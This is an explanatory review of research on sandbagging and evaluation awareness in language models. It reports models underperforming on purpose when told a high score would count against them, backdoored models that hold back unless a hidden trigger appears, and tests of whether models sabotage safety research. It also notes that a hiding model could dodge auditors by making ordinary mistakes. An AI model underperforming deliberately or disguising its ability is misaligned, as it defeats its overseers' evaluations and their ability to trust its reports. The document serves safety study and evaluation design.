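Haroen, Lorkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Propensities Please*, tested how stakes affect wrong answers. They instructed the open model Kimi K2.6 to pursue a hidden goal and gave it data-analysis questions. Some came with a note describing them as a test for dangerous abilities, in which a high score would count against the model. Kimi underperformed on 43% of the questions with the note and on none without it. If the failures were random breakdowns, they should have appeared in both conditions.

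Grouping the cases by the model's written reasoning shows an even sharper difference. Kimi underperformed in about 95% of the cases where it accepted the note as true, compared with 6% of those where it doubted the note. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on invented documents that made the note more credible, and underperformance rose to 96%. If a note has no effect, that is therefore weak evidence against sandbagging, because the model may not have believed the note.

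This experiment shows what sandbagging could look like, but it doesn't show that models do it unprompted. Haroen and colleagues searched 13 open models for any that naturally hide their aims under oversight and found none. In *Finding Ceiling of Evaluation-Awareness*, Chaudhary (2026) found that underperformance in older models varied with the stated stakes and the type of task, but excluded one model from the final results because its scores of zero looked like task failure.

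Scores alone can sometimes reveal deliberate failure. Someone guessing on 100 four-option questions will get about 25 right, and the chance of getting 10 or fewer is less than one in a thousand. A person who scores that low probably knows the answers and is avoiding them. Clinicians use this principle to detect patients who fake poor memory. But in *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026), small models told to underperform mostly favoured certain answer positions instead of avoiding the right answer. A model that always chooses B will score about 25% if the correct answers are evenly spread, which looks like ignorance. We can't apply this test to a farewell, because it contains no answer to score.

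*Sandbagging in a Simple Survival Bandit Problem* (2025) proposes a statistical test that uses a series of scores to distinguish sandbagging from incompetence. The test might help if an agent's farewells always began just as its scores approached a danger threshold, but a single farewell provides too little data.

### Awareness of being tested

Models can often recognise a test, but it is hard to show that this changes their behaviour. Apollo Research at first treated a correlation in its GPT-5 results as clear evidence that the model deceived less when it was aware it was being tested, but later withdrew that interpretation. A correlation between remarks about testing and good behaviour could arise because some scenarios are both more artificial and less tempting.

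A model's written reasoning helps evaluators interpret a test, as long as the model writes down what matters. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes using AI to review GPT-5's reasoning, which helped METR conclude that the model was unlikely to be underperforming strategically. The trade outlet Forkast, covering Apollo's later tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, quotes the company's warning that fewer remarks about being tested could mean less awareness or only less visible awareness. In one sandbagging test, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to work out what the evaluators wanted but misidentified the test's purpose. A model that makes this mistake might respond to stakes the evaluator did not intend.

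In the UK AI Security Institute's *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) placed four models in simulated work at an AI company and tested whether they would sabotage safety research and whether they could tell an evaluation from real use. METR believes that scaffold prompts and the exact task instructions can also influence how often a model cheats, so evaluators should vary these before attributing a change to awareness of testing.

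### Has anyone made the comparison?

No published study appears to have tested whether farewells or loops in long sessions depend on stakes, task content and signs that the model is being tested. The closest is *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), in which one team had to tell deliberately weakened models from harmless but odd ones. The two weakened models performed worse on some tests unless the input contained a hidden trigger. Of the three harmless models, one sometimes switched among Greek, Chinese and Arabic, one overused double negatives, and one was a small model disguised as a larger one.

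After 160 person-hours of reading transcripts, trying prompts and probing activations, the auditors classified only one model correctly. They estimated a probability of over 90% that each harmless model was a sandbagger, and recommended deploying an actual sandbagger. The rules rewarded high confidence, so the auditors may have exaggerated theirs.

Their mistakes are relevant to off-task outputs. An automated reader took garbled words in the double-negative model's chemistry answers as signs of sandbagging. The auditors found the disguised small model suspicious partly because it repeated commands that had already failed, which weak models often do. The sandbagger they missed closely imitated a weaker model and produced no strange messages. A model trying to hide its ability has good reason to make ordinary mistakes, because an off-task output such as a soup recipe would attract attention.

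Fine-tuning on a single correct example restored the hidden performance of both sandbaggers, although the auditors ran out of time to try it on one during the game. The same fine-tuning sometimes improved harmless models too, so an improvement does not prove sandbagging. The tests were much shorter than the sessions in which farewells usually appear, and the researchers had trained the underperformance into the models directly.

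A direct comparison would need about 140 sessions in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in farewells from 5% to 15% of sessions. There are three changes to test and each session involves hours of work, which may be why nobody has published such a comparison.
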